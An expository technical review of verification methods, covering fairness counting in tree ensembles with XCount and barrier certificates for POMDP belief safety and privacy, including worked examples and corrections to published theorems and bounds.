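A proof about one input does not apply to others, but a bank checking whether its model treats men and women alike needs an answer that covers every possible applicant. Verifiers for this question look for a sensitive pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in chosen features, such as sex or age, but get clearly different outputs. Naik and colleagues point out that recent tools based on integer constraints or MILP stop after finding one pair, so the bank cannot tell whether the problem is rare or widespread.

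They count sensitive boxes instead. A box is sensitive if another box lies at most $d$ thresholds away on the sensitive features, matches it on all other features, and has an output that differs by more than a gap $G$. In their example with nine boxes, the first feature is sensitive, $d = 1$ and $G = 80$. Two neighbouring boxes have outputs of −15 and 70, a difference of 85, and no other pair exceeds the gap, so two boxes are sensitive.

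The tool XCount splits the problem by fixing the sensitive features to one pair of nearby settings at a time, which rules out many branches of the trees. It then subtracts the outputs for one setting from those for the other and stores the result as a decision diagram, a graph that merges repeated parts of a tree and can be used to count solutions without listing them.

Adding up the counts would overstate the total, because the same box can belong to several pairs. An age between 30 and 40, for example, has a neighbouring interval on either side. XCount avoids double counting by keeping a random sample of the sensitive boxes. Before it draws boxes from a new pair of settings, it removes any box in the sample that belongs to that pair, so a box that appears in many pairs is no more likely to end up in the sample than one that appears once. When the sample gets too large, XCount discards each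 box with probability one half and halves the sampling rate. At the end it divides the size of the sample by the rate, so 500 boxes at a rate of 1/1,024 give an estimate of 512,000. In the experiments, XCount was configured to guarantee an estimate within 10 per cent of the true count with at least 90 per cent probability.

Naik and colleagues ran XCount on 3,194 problems from ten data sets, with a limit of half an hour and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. XCount solved 1,552 problems, compared with 721 for the best general-purpose counting program and 153 for a method that used a single decision diagram for the whole ensemble. Where the exact count was available, 99 per cent of XCount's estimates were within 10 per cent of it. Size is still the main obstacle. XCount finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds,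 and the largest ensemble had 4,597 thresholds.

The count is hard to interpret as a measure of fairness. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1 per cent of the input space. But every box counts the same, whether it describes thousands of applicants or a combination of features that no person has, so a model could meet the limit and still treat a large share of real applicants unfairly. To rule this out, the regulator would have to weight each box by the number of people in it.

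It is safer to use the counts to compare versions of the same model. Naik and colleagues trained ensembles on census data with four strengths of regularization, a penalty during training that discourages unnecessary splits. They divided the input space into boxes using the thresholds of all four versions, so every count covered the same boxes. Stronger regularization generally lowered the number of sensitive boxes, and accuracy hardly changed.

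## A barrier certificate for beliefs, with an example worked by hand

A safety proof for a POMDP has to bound the belief in the unsafe states after every possible sequence of sensor readings. Ahmadi and colleagues obtain such proofs by treating the belief update as a switched system, which follows one of several update rules at each step and can change rules between steps.

### Actions as modes, observations as inputs

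Write $f_a(b,z)$ for the new belief that Bayes' rule gives after action $a$ and observation $z$. The belief then evolves by

$$b_t = f_a(b_{t-1}, z_t).$$

Each action selects an update rule, or mode, and the observation is an external input to that rule. The observation is random, but a proof that covers every possible observation does not need their probabilities. Ahmadi and colleagues compare the update to the Kalman filter, a standard way to track a moving object from noisy measurements. The filter's belief consists of an estimated state and a measure of its uncertainty, and each measurement updates both.

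The belief can also be that of an intruder who watches a system's actions and tries to work out whether it is in a secret state, as in *Privacy Verification in POMDPs via Barrier Certificates* (Ahmadi, Wu and colleagues, 2018). The secret states take the place of the unsafe ones, and the proof shows that the intruder's confidence never exceeds λ.

A proof may cover one policy or all of them. A fixed policy divides the set of beliefs into regions and assigns an action to each, so the current belief determines the mode. With arbitrary actions, any mode may follow any other. A proof for arbitrary actions is stronger because it still holds if someone replaces the policy or the policy malfunctions, provided that whoever chooses the actions knows no more than the history in the belief. If an operator looked inside the machine, the choice of action could reveal information about the state that the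 belief update would ignore. But a proof for arbitrary actions is often impossible, because most machines become unsafe if the operator does the wrong thing for long enough.

### The barrier theorem

Let $u(b) = \sum_{q \in Q_u} b(q)$ be the total belief in the set $Q_u$ of unsafe states. The aim is to prove that $u(b_\tau) \le \lambda$ at a chosen time τ. Ahmadi and colleagues look for a function $B(t,b)$ of time and belief that satisfies three conditions:

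- **End:** $B(\tau,b) > 0$ for every belief with $u(b) > \lambda$.
- **Start:** $B(0,b) < 0$ for every belief the system may start with.
- **Step:** $B(t, f_a(b,z)) \le B(t-1, b)$ for every time $t$ from 1 to τ, every action $a$, every observation $z$ and every belief $b$.

If such a function exists, no sequence of actions and observations leads to a belief above λ at time τ. The proof is the same as for any barrier certificate. Along every sequence, $B(\tau,b_\tau) \le B(0,b_0) < 0$, but the end condition makes $B$ positive at time τ for every belief above λ, so $b_\tau$ cannot be one of those beliefs.

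For a fixed policy π, the step condition has to hold only for the action $a = \pi(b)$ at each belief $b$. The rest of the proof stays the same.

Unlike the certificate for the vehicle in its lane, $B$ can change with time. This is useful because the same belief can be harmless with one step left and dangerous with ten. It also means that the theorem gives a bound at time τ only. Consider a machine that cycles from idle to hot to cooling and back to idle, where hot is unsafe, and suppose that it starts idle. For τ = 2 and any λ between 0 and 1, the functions

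$$B(0,b) = b(\text{cooling}) - \lambda, \qquad B(1,b) = b(\text{idle}) - \lambda, \qquad B(2,b) = b(\text{hot}) - \lambda$$

meet all three conditions. The step condition holds with equality, because the machine is idle now exactly when it was cooling one step ago. At time 2 the machine is indeed cooling, but at time 1 it was certainly hot. In their privacy paper, Ahmadi and colleagues state one corollary as a guarantee for every time up to τ, although its end condition applies only at τ, and this example contradicts it. Requiring the end condition at every time from 0 to τ repairs the statement, and the proof needs no other change. If $B$ does not depend on time at all, the same argument covers the whole future.

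### An alarm that is right 80 per cent of the time

Take a machine that is faulty with probability 0.1 and whose condition does not change. At every step an alarm either sounds or stays silent, and it is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the machine is faulty or sound. The operator's only action is to listen. One number $b$, the belief in a fault, describes the whole belief, and Bayes' rule gives

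$$f(b,\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.2+0.6\,b}, \qquad f(b,\text{silence}) = \frac{0.2\,b}{0.8-0.6\,b}.$$

The denominators are the probabilities of hearing an alarm and of hearing nothing. A belief of 0.1 rises to 0.308 after one alarm or falls to 0.027 after one silence.

Let τ = 1 and λ = 0.5. A certificate is

$$B(0,b) = b - 0.2, \qquad B(1,b) = 0.64\,(b-0.5).$$

The end condition holds because $0.64(b-0.5)$ is positive whenever $b$ exceeds 0.5. The start condition holds because $B(0,0.1) = -0.1$. The step condition has to hold for both readings and for every belief from 0 to 1, not just for 0.1. After an alarm, putting everything over the common denominator gives

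$$B(0,b) - B\bigl(1,f(b,\text{alarm})\bigr) = \frac{0.6\,(b-0.2)^2}{0.2+0.6\,b},$$

which cannot be negative, since the numerator is a square and the denominator is positive. After a silence, the difference is

$$B(0,b) - B\bigl(1,f(b,\text{silence})\bigr) = \frac{0.6\,b(1-b) + 0.096}{0.8-0.6\,b},$$

which is positive because $b$ lies between 0 and 1. This completes the proof that the belief after one reading is at most 0.5.

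The numbers 0.2 and 0.64 come from a tangent. A single alarm raises a belief of 0.2 to exactly 0.5. The curve of the belief after an alarm, plotted against $b$, flattens as it rises, so each of its tangents lies on or above it. Multiplying the curve by 0.64 makes its slope at 0.2 equal to 1, so $b - 0.2$ is the tangent to $0.64\,(f(b,\text{alarm})-0.5)$ at that point. Using the tangent at 0.1 instead gives a certificate for every λ above 0.308, which is the best possible result for one reading. Repeating the construction backwards from a later τ also works, so for this machine straight lines can certify any λ above the belief that τ alarms in a row would produce.

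With λ still at 0.5, no function is a certificate for τ = 2. Two alarms raise the belief from 0.1 to 0.308 and then to 0.64, which a certificate would prove impossible.

The answer changes if the operator can also service the machine, which always makes it sound, and follows the policy "service if the belief exceeds 0.2, otherwise listen". If the belief is 0.2 or less, one reading can raise it to at most 0.5. If the belief is higher, the operator services the machine and the belief drops to zero. The belief therefore never exceeds 0.5. If the proof has to cover arbitrary actions, the safety proof still fails at τ = 2, because an operator may hear two alarms and do nothing.

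### What a bound on belief guarantees

These are the possible outcomes of two readings when the operator only listens:

| Readings | Probability | Belief in a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two alarms | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| One alarm and one silence, in either order | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Two silences | 0.58 | 0.007 |

The average of the beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must be 0.1, because listening to an alarm does not affect whether the machine is faulty. The unconditional probability of a fault at τ = 2 is therefore far below λ = 0.5. The system still fails the test because, in an outcome that occurs one time in ten, the machine is faulty 64 per cent of the time.

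A certificate guarantees that no observation sequence, however unlikely, leads the operator to assign danger a probability above λ. The unconditional probability of danger at time τ is an average of these beliefs, so it is also at most λ. The converse does not hold, so an owner who cares only about how often machines are faulty across a large fleet needs much less than the certificate provides, and may see an acceptable system rejected. The stronger guarantee suits someone who must justify each decision on the evidence available at the time, such as an operator who must not run a machine that is probably broken.

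Prajna's certificates for systems with random noise require only that the average of $B$ does not increase. For the machine without servicing, the belief itself meets this requirement, so the probability of ever reaching a belief of 0.5 is at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The true probability is about 0.16. The certificate therefore guarantees that the belief stays below 0.5 for ever with a probability of at least 80 per cent, while the worst-case method can give no guarantee beyond the first reading.

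Neither kind of bound on the belief at a given time limits the probability that the machine has been unsafe at some point. Suppose a machine with no sensor has a momentary fault with probability 0.1 at every step, independently of the past. The belief in a fault is 0.1 at every step, so a bound of 0.15 holds at all times. But the probability of at least one fault in twenty steps is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.88. This matters when a single visit to an unsafe state is enough to cause harm, as with a crash. Ahmadi and colleagues describe safety in words as a bound on the probability of "reaching" the unsafe states, which suggests the probability of being unsafe at some point, but their formula bounds the belief at time τ.

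The theorem can still handle crashes if each state records whether the system has ever been unsafe. Each original state then has two versions, one for histories that have avoided the unsafe states and one for histories that have not, and the second versions form the new unsafe set. The belief in that set at τ is the probability, given the observations, that the system has been unsafe at any time up to τ. In the example, this probability reaches 0.88 after twenty steps, and no certificate exists for 0.15. The construction at most doubles the number of states.

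### A certificate that always exists

Whenever the system is safe at τ with some margin, one certificate is available without any search. Define

$$W(\tau,b) = u(b)-\lambda, \qquad W(t-1,b) = \max_{a,\,z}\ W\bigl(t, f_a(b,z)\bigr),$$

where the maximum runs over all actions and all observations that are possible at $b$. This is the worst-case value-to-go, the largest excess over λ that the remaining actions and observations can produce. The end condition holds by definition. The step condition holds because a maximum is at least as large as each of the values it is taken over. The start condition requires that even the worst sequence ends below λ, so $W$ is a certificate exactly when the system is safe with a margin. For the alarm machine at τ = 1, $W(0,0.1) = 0.308 - 0.5 = -0.192$. At τ = 2 the value is 0.64 − 0.5 = 0.14, which is positive, and the start condition fails.

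If the worst sequence ends exactly at λ, the system is safe but $W(0,b_0)$ is zero. No continuous certificate exists in that case, because a continuous function that is positive on all beliefs just above λ cannot be negative at λ. A discontinuous certificate does exist, and the same recursion produces one if it starts from 1 on the unsafe beliefs and −1 on all others.

Recursions like this one are a form of dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. In *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Lesser and Oishi (2014) use one to compute the probability of staying safe under noisy observation, but solve it only approximately.

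Computing $W$ exactly is no easier than trying every sequence. With two actions and two readings, each step multiplies the number of sequences by four. Along each sequence, the final belief in danger is a ratio of two linear functions of the starting belief, and $W(0,b)$ is the largest of these ratios minus λ. The alarm machine doesn't require trying every sequence because an alarm is always the worst reading, but most models have no such obvious worst case.

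For a fixed τ and one known starting belief, the question of whether the bound holds at τ is decidable, because an algorithm can try all of the finitely many sequences, though this is often impractical. Ahmadi and colleagues call the question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case, but that is true when the bound has to hold for all time under arbitrary actions. If the sensor reveals nothing, this harder question is equivalent to a problem about probabilistic automata that computer scientists have long known to be undecidable.

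A verifier needs a certificate simple enough to find and check, which in practice means a polynomial of low degree. For a fixed τ and arbitrary actions, some polynomial certificate exists whenever the system has a margin and every observation is possible at every belief. Under these conditions $W$ is continuous, so polynomials can approximate it arbitrarily closely on the set of beliefs. The certificate replaces each $W(t,b)$ with a polynomial whose error is at most δ, and adds a constant that shrinks by slightly more than 2δ at every step. This decrease offsets the approximation errors, so the step condition still holds. The decreases add up to roughly 2τδ, which stays within the margin if δ is small enough. The argument gives no useful bound on the degree, which can be very high when the margin is small or τ is large.

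Even this can fail for guarantees over all time. The earlier policy of servicing the machine when the belief exceeds 0.2 keeps the belief at or below 0.5 forever, but no polynomial of any degree in the belief alone meets the step condition and certifies this. From any belief $b$ between 0 and 0.2, a silence lowers the belief, and an alarm immediately afterwards brings it back to exactly $b$, because the two readings are equally informative and cancel out. Since $B$ cannot increase on either step, it must have the same value at $b$ and at the lowered belief. Further silences lower the belief towards zero without changing $B$, so a continuous $B$ has the same value at $b$ as at 0, and is therefore constant from 0 to 0.2. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, and a constant cannot be negative at the start and positive on the unsafe beliefs.

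The problem here is the requirement that $B$ never increase. It is enough for a proof that a belief with $B \le 0$ never leads to one with $B > 0$, and the straight line $B = b - 0.5$ meets this weaker condition.

### The sum-of-squares program

To find $B$ by computer, Ahmadi and colleagues assume that it is a polynomial and turn each condition into a statement about sums of squares. The belief update is not a polynomial, since Bayes' rule divides. It has the form $f_a(b,z) = M_a(b,z)/N_a(b,z)$, where the entries of $M_a$ and the denominator $N_a$ are linear in $b$, and $N_a$ is the probability of observing $z$. If $B$ has degree $d$ in the belief, multiplying by $N_a^d$ removes every denominator. For example, with $d = 2$, a term $(M/N)^2$ becomes $M^2$ and a term $M/N$ becomes $MN$. Because $N_a$ is positive for every observation that can occur, the multiplication does not change the direction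 of an inequality, and the step condition becomes

$$D(b) \;=\; N_a^d\left( B(t-1,b) - B\!\left(t,\frac{M_a}{N_a}\right)\right) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every belief } b.$$

There is one such inequality for every action, observation and time step. The polynomial $D$ can have degree $2d$, so clearing the denominators may double the degree the solver has to handle.

For the alarm machine, $d$ is 1 and the two polynomials are the numerators found by hand. After an alarm, $D = 0.6(b-0.2)^2$, which is already a sum of squares. After a silence, $D = 0.6\,b(1-b) + 0.096$, which is positive for every probability $b$ but is not a sum of squares, because it is negative at, say, $b = 2$. The remedy is the same as for the edge of the vehicle's lane. Since $b(1-b)$ is non-negative exactly when $b$ is between 0 and 1, the program may subtract a multiple of it before requiring the remainder to be a sum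 of squares. Subtracting $0.6\,b(1-b)$ leaves 0.096, the square of about 0.31.

With more states, a belief is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to one, and the program looks for a representation

$$D(b) = \sigma(b) + \sum_q r_q(b)\,b(q) + h(b)\Bigl(1-\sum_q b(q)\Bigr),$$

where σ and every $r_q$ are sums of squares and $h$ is any polynomial. On a genuine belief, the last term is zero and the others are non-negative, so $D$ is too.

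The program in Ahmadi and colleagues' 2019 paper omits these extra terms and requires $D$ itself to be a sum of squares. This is sound, because a sum of squares is non-negative for all real numbers and therefore for all beliefs. But the requirement rejects many valid certificates. For the alarm machine, the only degree-one functions that meet it are constant over all beliefs, so they cannot prove safety.

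The extra terms for the set of beliefs are also needed to apply Putinar's theorem, which Ahmadi and colleagues quote in their appendix. The theorem guarantees that a polynomial strictly positive on a bounded set of this kind has such a representation, if the multipliers may have a high enough degree. A polynomial certificate built from $W$ can satisfy every condition strictly. So for a fixed τ, arbitrary actions and a system with a margin, a search that keeps raising the degrees eventually succeeds.

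When the degrees and λ are given, all the conditions are linear in the unknown coefficients of $B$ and the multipliers, so the search is a semidefinite program. To find the smallest λ that the program can certify, the user tries one value after another. A fixed policy requires another multiplier for each inequality that describes the region where an action applies.

### The sign in the end condition

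The end condition has to hold only where $u(b) > \lambda$, so it also needs a multiplier. A correct form asks for a sum of squares $p$ and a constant $s > 0$ such that

$$B(\tau,b) - p(b)\,\bigl(u(b)-\lambda\bigr) - s \quad \text{is a sum of squares.}$$

If $\sigma$ denotes that sum of squares, then $B = \sigma + p\,(u-\lambda) + s$. Wherever $u \ge \lambda$, the first two terms are non-negative, so $B$ is at least $s$. The alarm machine's certificate needs a small adjustment, because its $B(1,b)$ is zero at $b = 0.5$. Adding 0.05 to both $B(0,b)$ and $B(1,b)$ leaves the step condition unchanged and keeps $B(0,0.1)$ negative, at −0.05. With $p = 0.64$ and $s = 0.05$, $\sigma$ is then identically zero, which is a sum of squares.

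The privacy paper of April 2018 gives this form. Two later preprints, *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2018) and *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019), put a plus sign in front of $p$. Rearranging then gives $B = \sigma - p\,(u-\lambda) + s$, which guarantees that $B$ is positive on the safe side, where $u \le \lambda$. The start and step conditions make $B$ negative at τ along every sequence, so together the conditions prove that the final belief exceeds λ, which is the opposite of safety.

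A machine without a sensor shows how this could go wrong. Suppose it starts with a belief in a fault of 0.1, and one run breaks a sound machine with probability 0.8. The belief after the run is $0.8 + 0.2b$, or 0.82. Let λ = 0.5 and τ = 1, and take

$$B(0,b) = -0.2 - 0.2\,b, \qquad B(1,b) = 0.6 - b.$$

At the start, $B(0,0.1) = -0.22$. The step condition holds with equality, since $0.6 - (0.8+0.2b) = -0.2-0.2b$. With $p = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, the printed end condition gives $(0.6-b) + (b-0.5) - 0.1 = 0$, which is a sum of squares. All the printed conditions hold, so a user who relied on them would conclude that the belief in a fault is at most 0.5. The function fails the correct condition, because $B(1,b)$ is negative at the unsafe belief 0.82.

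Only the sum-of-squares version has the mistake. The inequalities in the barrier theorem are correct in both preprints, and each preprint's appendix contains the general rule that implies the minus sign.

The 2018 preprint on uncertain POMDPs has a similar problem in another term. It covers interval POMDPs, in which some probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. The barrier theorem extends to them if the step condition is required for every value $\theta$ that an uncertain probability can take. If the interval runs from $l$ to $h$, the product $(l-\theta)(h-\theta)$ is negative inside it and positive outside. Ahmadi and colleagues subtract a multiple of this product from $D$, which proves the step condition at the ends of the interval and outside it, but not between the ends. Adding the multiple instead proves the condition between the ends.

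The plus sign printed in the end condition is correct for a different task, proving that the belief in a set of desirable states is at least λ. Most of the numerical results in the two preprints are lower bounds of this kind on beliefs, such as the belief that a student has learned the right answer or that a Mars rover has identified a rock. The rover experiment also includes an upper bound of 0.1 on the belief that the rover has slipped, which requires a minus sign.

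## Belief certificates tried on inventory, advertising, teaching and a Mars rover

In three papers from 2018 and 2019, Ahmadi and colleagues tried their method on a company's inventory, a website's audience, a learner on a grid and a Mars rover. The models are small, so a reader can recompute many of the results by hand. Several of the published bounds fail this check, and one of the theorems behind them is false as printed.

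### A company's stock as a secret

The first trial, taken from Wu and Lin's *Privacy Preserving Controller Synthesis via Belief Abstraction* (2018), is about privacy. An outsider watches a company's purchases to work out whether its stock is unusually low or high, which a supplier could use to raise prices. Older definitions of this kind of privacy, called opacity, treat a secret as lost only when the observer is certain of it, but Ahmadi and colleagues treat it as lost once the observer's belief in the secret states exceeds a limit λ. They apply this limit at every moment instead of to an average over time, because an observer who is usually unsure may still be nearly certain at one moment.

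The stock is normal, low or high, and the low and high levels are secret. The company can make two kinds of purchase. After purchase 1, the stock is normal with probability 0.15, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on whether it was normal, low or high before. After purchase 2, these probabilities are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.1. At first the observer sees only which purchase the company makes. The belief update then involves no division, so a semidefinite program can search for a quadratic certificate directly. Ahmadi and colleagues report finding a certificate for λ = 0.85 in 2.6 seconds. The smallest λ for which they could find one was 0.42.

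The bound of 0.85 is true, but 0.42 is impossible. Whatever the observer believed before a purchase, the new belief in normal stock is an average of the three probabilities for that purchase, so it is at most 0.35. The belief in the secret states is therefore at least 0.65 after every purchase.

The mistake probably comes from the starting probabilities, which the paper gives as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. They add up to 0.5 instead of 1, and a purchase does not change the total, so every belief in the calculation is half its proper size. With the starting values doubled, the belief in the secret states begins at 0.8 and never exceeds 0.823. Half of 0.823 is 0.411, just below the reported bound of 0.42. Doubling that bound too would give a correct bound of 0.84.

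In the second version, the observer also sees whether the interval between purchases is short or long. After purchase 2, a long interval has probability 0.2 if the stock is normal, 0.4 if it is low and 0.8 if it is high. Ahmadi and colleagues found no certificate for λ = 0.42, even with polynomials of degree ten. They then looked for the smallest λ they could certify at each degree:

| Degree of the certificate | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
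|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest λ reported | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Seconds | 5.4 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 27.1 |

They read the table as showing that a higher degree gives a tighter bound, but all five bounds are false. If the company makes purchase 2 and a long interval follows, Bayes' rule raises the belief in the secret states to 0.916. A second such purchase and interval raise it to 0.939, which is above every value in the table. The faulty starting probabilities cannot explain this, because Bayes' rule divides by the total, which cancels the halving. The sequence is not rare either, since two purchases of this kind produce two long intervals about 30 per cent of the time. Whatever the starting belief, the belief in the secret states is at most 0.963 after one purchase and one interval, so the smallest true bound lies between 0.939 and 0.963.

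The conditions for this program are correct as printed, so the error must be in the code or in the solver's arithmetic. The published certificates support this. A certificate must be negative at the starting belief, but the quadratic for λ = 0.85 is about 2.8 there. The degree-two polynomial for the version with intervals is positive at every belief, including the starting one, where it is about 7.3, so it does not separate any beliefs from the others. Substituting the starting belief into each function would have exposed both problems.

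The model also assumes that an observer can't infer anything about the current stock from a purchase. But in Wu and Lin's setting, the company sees its stock when it decides what to buy. If it made purchase 2 only when the stock was low, an observer who knew this rule could infer from that purchase that the stock was low. The belief update leaves this information out, so even a correct bound would hold only if the company chose its purchases without looking at its stock.

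Later research on privacy has used other methods. *On Approximate Opacity of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) replaces the system with a finite model and works backwards through it to measure how secure the system is. *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (2026) keeps barrier certificates, but its certificates are lower bounds, one for each time step, on the probability of reaching a target set at a fixed time when some disturbances are random and an adversary chooses the others.

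### Advertising, and a fence around the reachable beliefs

The second trial asks which beliefs a system can reach at all. A website streams content to a viewer whose interest is low, medium or high, and at each step it may insert an advertisement. It cannot see the viewer's interest, only the number of likes. These follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 2, 4 or 6 depending on the level of interest. The model sorts the counts into up to three likes, four to six, and more than six. The policy inserts an advertisement whenever the belief in high interest is below one half. (In this model, advertisements tend to make a bored viewer more interested.)

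Ahmadi and colleagues start from equal belief in the three levels and ask whether the website can ever become certain that interest is high. For this they use a function $V$ of the belief that satisfies

$$V(b_0) \le 1, \qquad V(f_a(b,z)) < V(b) \ \text{ for every action } a, \text{ observation } z \text{ and belief } b \text{ with } V(b) \le 1.$$

The system cannot leave the set of beliefs with $V \le 1$. Unlike a barrier certificate, this method does not require the user to specify an unsafe set in advance. The accepted journal version of the paper calls $V$ "Lyapunov-like" because it resembles the Lyapunov functions of control theory but need not be positive or have its minimum at an equilibrium.

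For this model, Ahmadi and colleagues searched for one such function per action and kept only the beliefs inside both enclosures. The resulting set still included certainty that interest is high when the polynomials had degree one, but polynomials of degree three excluded it, in agreement with their simulations.

The conclusion is true, but it needs no search. Every transition and every observation in the model has positive probability. After any step, each level of interest therefore keeps some positive probability, and certainty is impossible. The same numbers also give a sharper result. The belief in high interest ends up highest when the website was already certain of it, shows no advertisement and then counts more than six likes. Before the count, the probabilities of low, medium and high interest are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the chances of so many likes are 0.0046, 0.1106 and 0.3937. Bayes'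 rule gives

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3937}{0.1 \times 0.0046 + 0.2 \times 0.1106 + 0.7 \times 0.3937} \approx 0.924.$$

So after any step, under any policy, the belief in high interest is below 0.925.

A deeper problem is that no continuous function can satisfy the theorem's conditions. The set of all beliefs is compact (closed and bounded), so a continuous $V$ has a smallest value on it, at some belief $b^*$. Since $V(b_0) \le 1$, the value at $b^*$ is also at most 1, and the theorem then requires the belief after $b^*$ to have a smaller value, which is impossible. Ahmadi and colleagues kept the strict inequality in the journal version. Their privacy paper also requires a strict decrease in its conditions for all time, which fails for the same reason.

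Replacing $<$ with $\le$ fixes this. If $V(b_0) \le 1$ and no step from inside the enclosure increases $V$, then $V(b_1) \le V(b_0) \le 1$, so $b_1$ is also inside, and the same argument applies to every later step. The program that Ahmadi and colleagues solved for the advertising model already has this weaker form. It lists a positive constant that would enforce a strict decrease, but the constant does not appear in the constraint.

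With this repair, the theorem is valid but still cannot produce the degree-three enclosure. $V$ is smallest at some belief $b^*$. None of the three possible observations may increase $V$, so $V$ must also be at its minimum at each of the three beliefs that can follow $b^*$. The possible beliefs form a triangle whose corners are the three certainties. The three new beliefs lie strictly inside it because all the probabilities are positive, and with these chances of likes they never lie on one line. Along the line through any two of them, $V$ is a polynomial in one variable that touches its minimum at two separate points. A nonconstant polynomial needs at least degree four for that, so a $V$ of degree three is constant along all three lines. Any line that crosses two of these lines at separate points inside the triangle also touches the minimum twice, so $V$ is constant along it too, and hence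 everywhere. A constant $V$ encloses all beliefs, including the one the enclosure was meant to exclude.

It would be enough to require that no belief inside the enclosure leads to one outside. The function $V(b) = b(\text{high})/0.925$ meets this condition, since no step leads to a belief in high interest above 0.925. This function has degree one, so a linear polynomial is enough under this condition.

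*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes constructing certificates for general nonlinear systems with noise as a largely open problem. It learns them by reinforcement learning on beliefs and gives conditions under which a learned value function has the properties of a Lyapunov function for noisy systems.

### Teaching on a grid

In the third trial, λ is a belief the system should reach. A learner stands on a 4×4 grid whose 16 squares represent hypotheses, and a teacher wants to lead the learner to a target square. Each example the teacher shows marks one square as explored. The learner prefers to move to a neighbouring square, but goes to the next closest one when all the neighbours are explored.

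The two teaching algorithms come from *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018), which studies how much a teacher gains by adapting to the learner's current state. Myopic greedily picks the example that gives the target the best worst-case rank among the hypotheses the learner still considers possible. Ada-L leads the learner through intermediate hypotheses that get progressively closer to the target.

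For a learner starting at square (1,1), Ahmadi and colleagues looked for the smallest number of examples τ after which the belief in the target is at least λ. They started at τ = 16 and lowered it until they could no longer find a certificate. All the polynomials had degree two. To save time, they replaced the sum-of-squares condition with a stricter one, which requires each diagonal entry of the matrix $Q$ to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

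| Target | Algorithm | Belief in the target, λ | Examples, τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | Myopic | 0.6 | 9 |
| (3,3) | Myopic | 0.8 | 11 |
| (3,3) | Ada-L | 0.8 | 6 |
| (3,3) | Ada-L | 0.9 | 7 |
| (3,4) | Myopic | 0.55 | 15 |
| (3,4) | Myopic | 0.8 | no certificate |
| (3,4) | Ada-L | 0.8 | 9 |
| (3,4) | Ada-L | 0.9 | 10 |

Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that Myopic teaches badly and that Ada-L is guaranteed to succeed. Their failure to find a certificate for Myopic is no evidence against it, because a search limited to degree two and to a stricter condition can easily miss a certificate that exists. The simulated teaching sequences, in which Myopic also does worse, are better evidence.

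The published model is also questionable because its states are only the 16 hypotheses, and predicting the learner's next move requires knowing which squares are already explored as well. In this trial, the teacher sees the learner's hypothesis at every step, so almost nothing is hidden, and the "belief" in the target is closer to a forecast of where the learner will be.

### Certificates split by region

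The guarantee for Ada-L depends on a theorem that divides the search into smaller problems. It allows a separate function $B_i$ for each region $i$ of the policy, where the policy takes action $a_i$. As printed, it requires:

- **End:** $B_i(\tau,b) > 0$ for every unsafe belief $b$ in region $i$.
- **Start:** $B_i(0,b_0) < 0$ for every $i$.
- **Step:** $B_i(t, f_{a_i}(b,z)) \le B_i(t-1,b)$ for every belief $b$ in region $i$, every observation $z$ and every time $t$ from 1 to τ.

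No condition relates one region's function to another's, although the belief can move between regions. The theorem is therefore false, and a system with two states and no sensor is a counterexample. This counterexample is not from the literature and no outside reviewer has checked it, but it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

Let $b$ be the belief in the unsafe state. When $b$ is at most 0.5, the policy takes action 1, which leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.6, whatever the state was before. When $b$ is above 0.5, it takes action 2, which always leads to the unsafe state. The starting belief is 0.2, λ is 0.9 and τ is 2. Take two functions that do not depend on time:

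$$B_1(b) = -1, \qquad B_2(b) = 0.1 - (b-0.75)^2.$$

In region 1, the end condition holds trivially because no belief up to 0.5 is unsafe. In region 2, every belief is within 0.25 of 0.75, so $B_2$ is at least $0.1 - 0.0625 = 0.0375$ and the end condition holds. At the start, $B_1$ is −1 and $B_2(0.2)$ is about −0.20, both negative. The step condition holds in region 1 because $B_1$ is constant. From region 2, the next belief is always 1, where $B_2$ equals 0.0375, its minimum over the region, so $B_2$ does not increase either.

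All the conditions hold, so the theorem implies a belief of at most 0.9 after two steps. But the actual beliefs are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

The paper's proof uses a weighted average of the functions as a single certificate for all beliefs. But the step condition limits $B_2$ only at beliefs in region 2. When the belief moves from 0.2 to 0.6, $B_2$ rises from −0.20 to 0.08, which the theorem's conditions allow.

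The missing condition concerns moves between regions. Whenever an observation takes a belief $b$ in region $i$ to a belief in region $j$, the functions must satisfy

$$B_j(t, f_{a_i}(b,z)) \le B_i(t-1,b).$$

This includes the case $i = j$, so it replaces the old step condition. The value of whichever function applies to the current belief then never rises, and the usual proof works. The start condition is needed only for the region that contains $b_0$. In the counterexample, the new condition would require 0.08 to be at most −1, so the two functions fail it. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* uses a link of this kind in a chain of functions, where the value of each function after a step is at most a constant times the value of the previous function before the step.

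The sum-of-squares version of the theorem is even weaker. It adds a multiplier to the start condition of each region, and if $b_0$ lies outside the region, a large enough multiplier satisfies the condition for any function. The constant function $B_i = 1$ then passes every test in that region, so the program tests only the region where the system starts. The certified values of τ for Myopic and Ada-L come from this program, so they are not proven. They may still be right, since the simulations are consistent with them.

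The accepted journal version by Ahmadi and colleagues (2020) repeats the three conditions and the proof unchanged. A companion theorem for enclosures, which uses a separate function $V$ for each region, has the same gap. It also requires the starting belief to lie in every region at once, which is impossible if the regions do not overlap.

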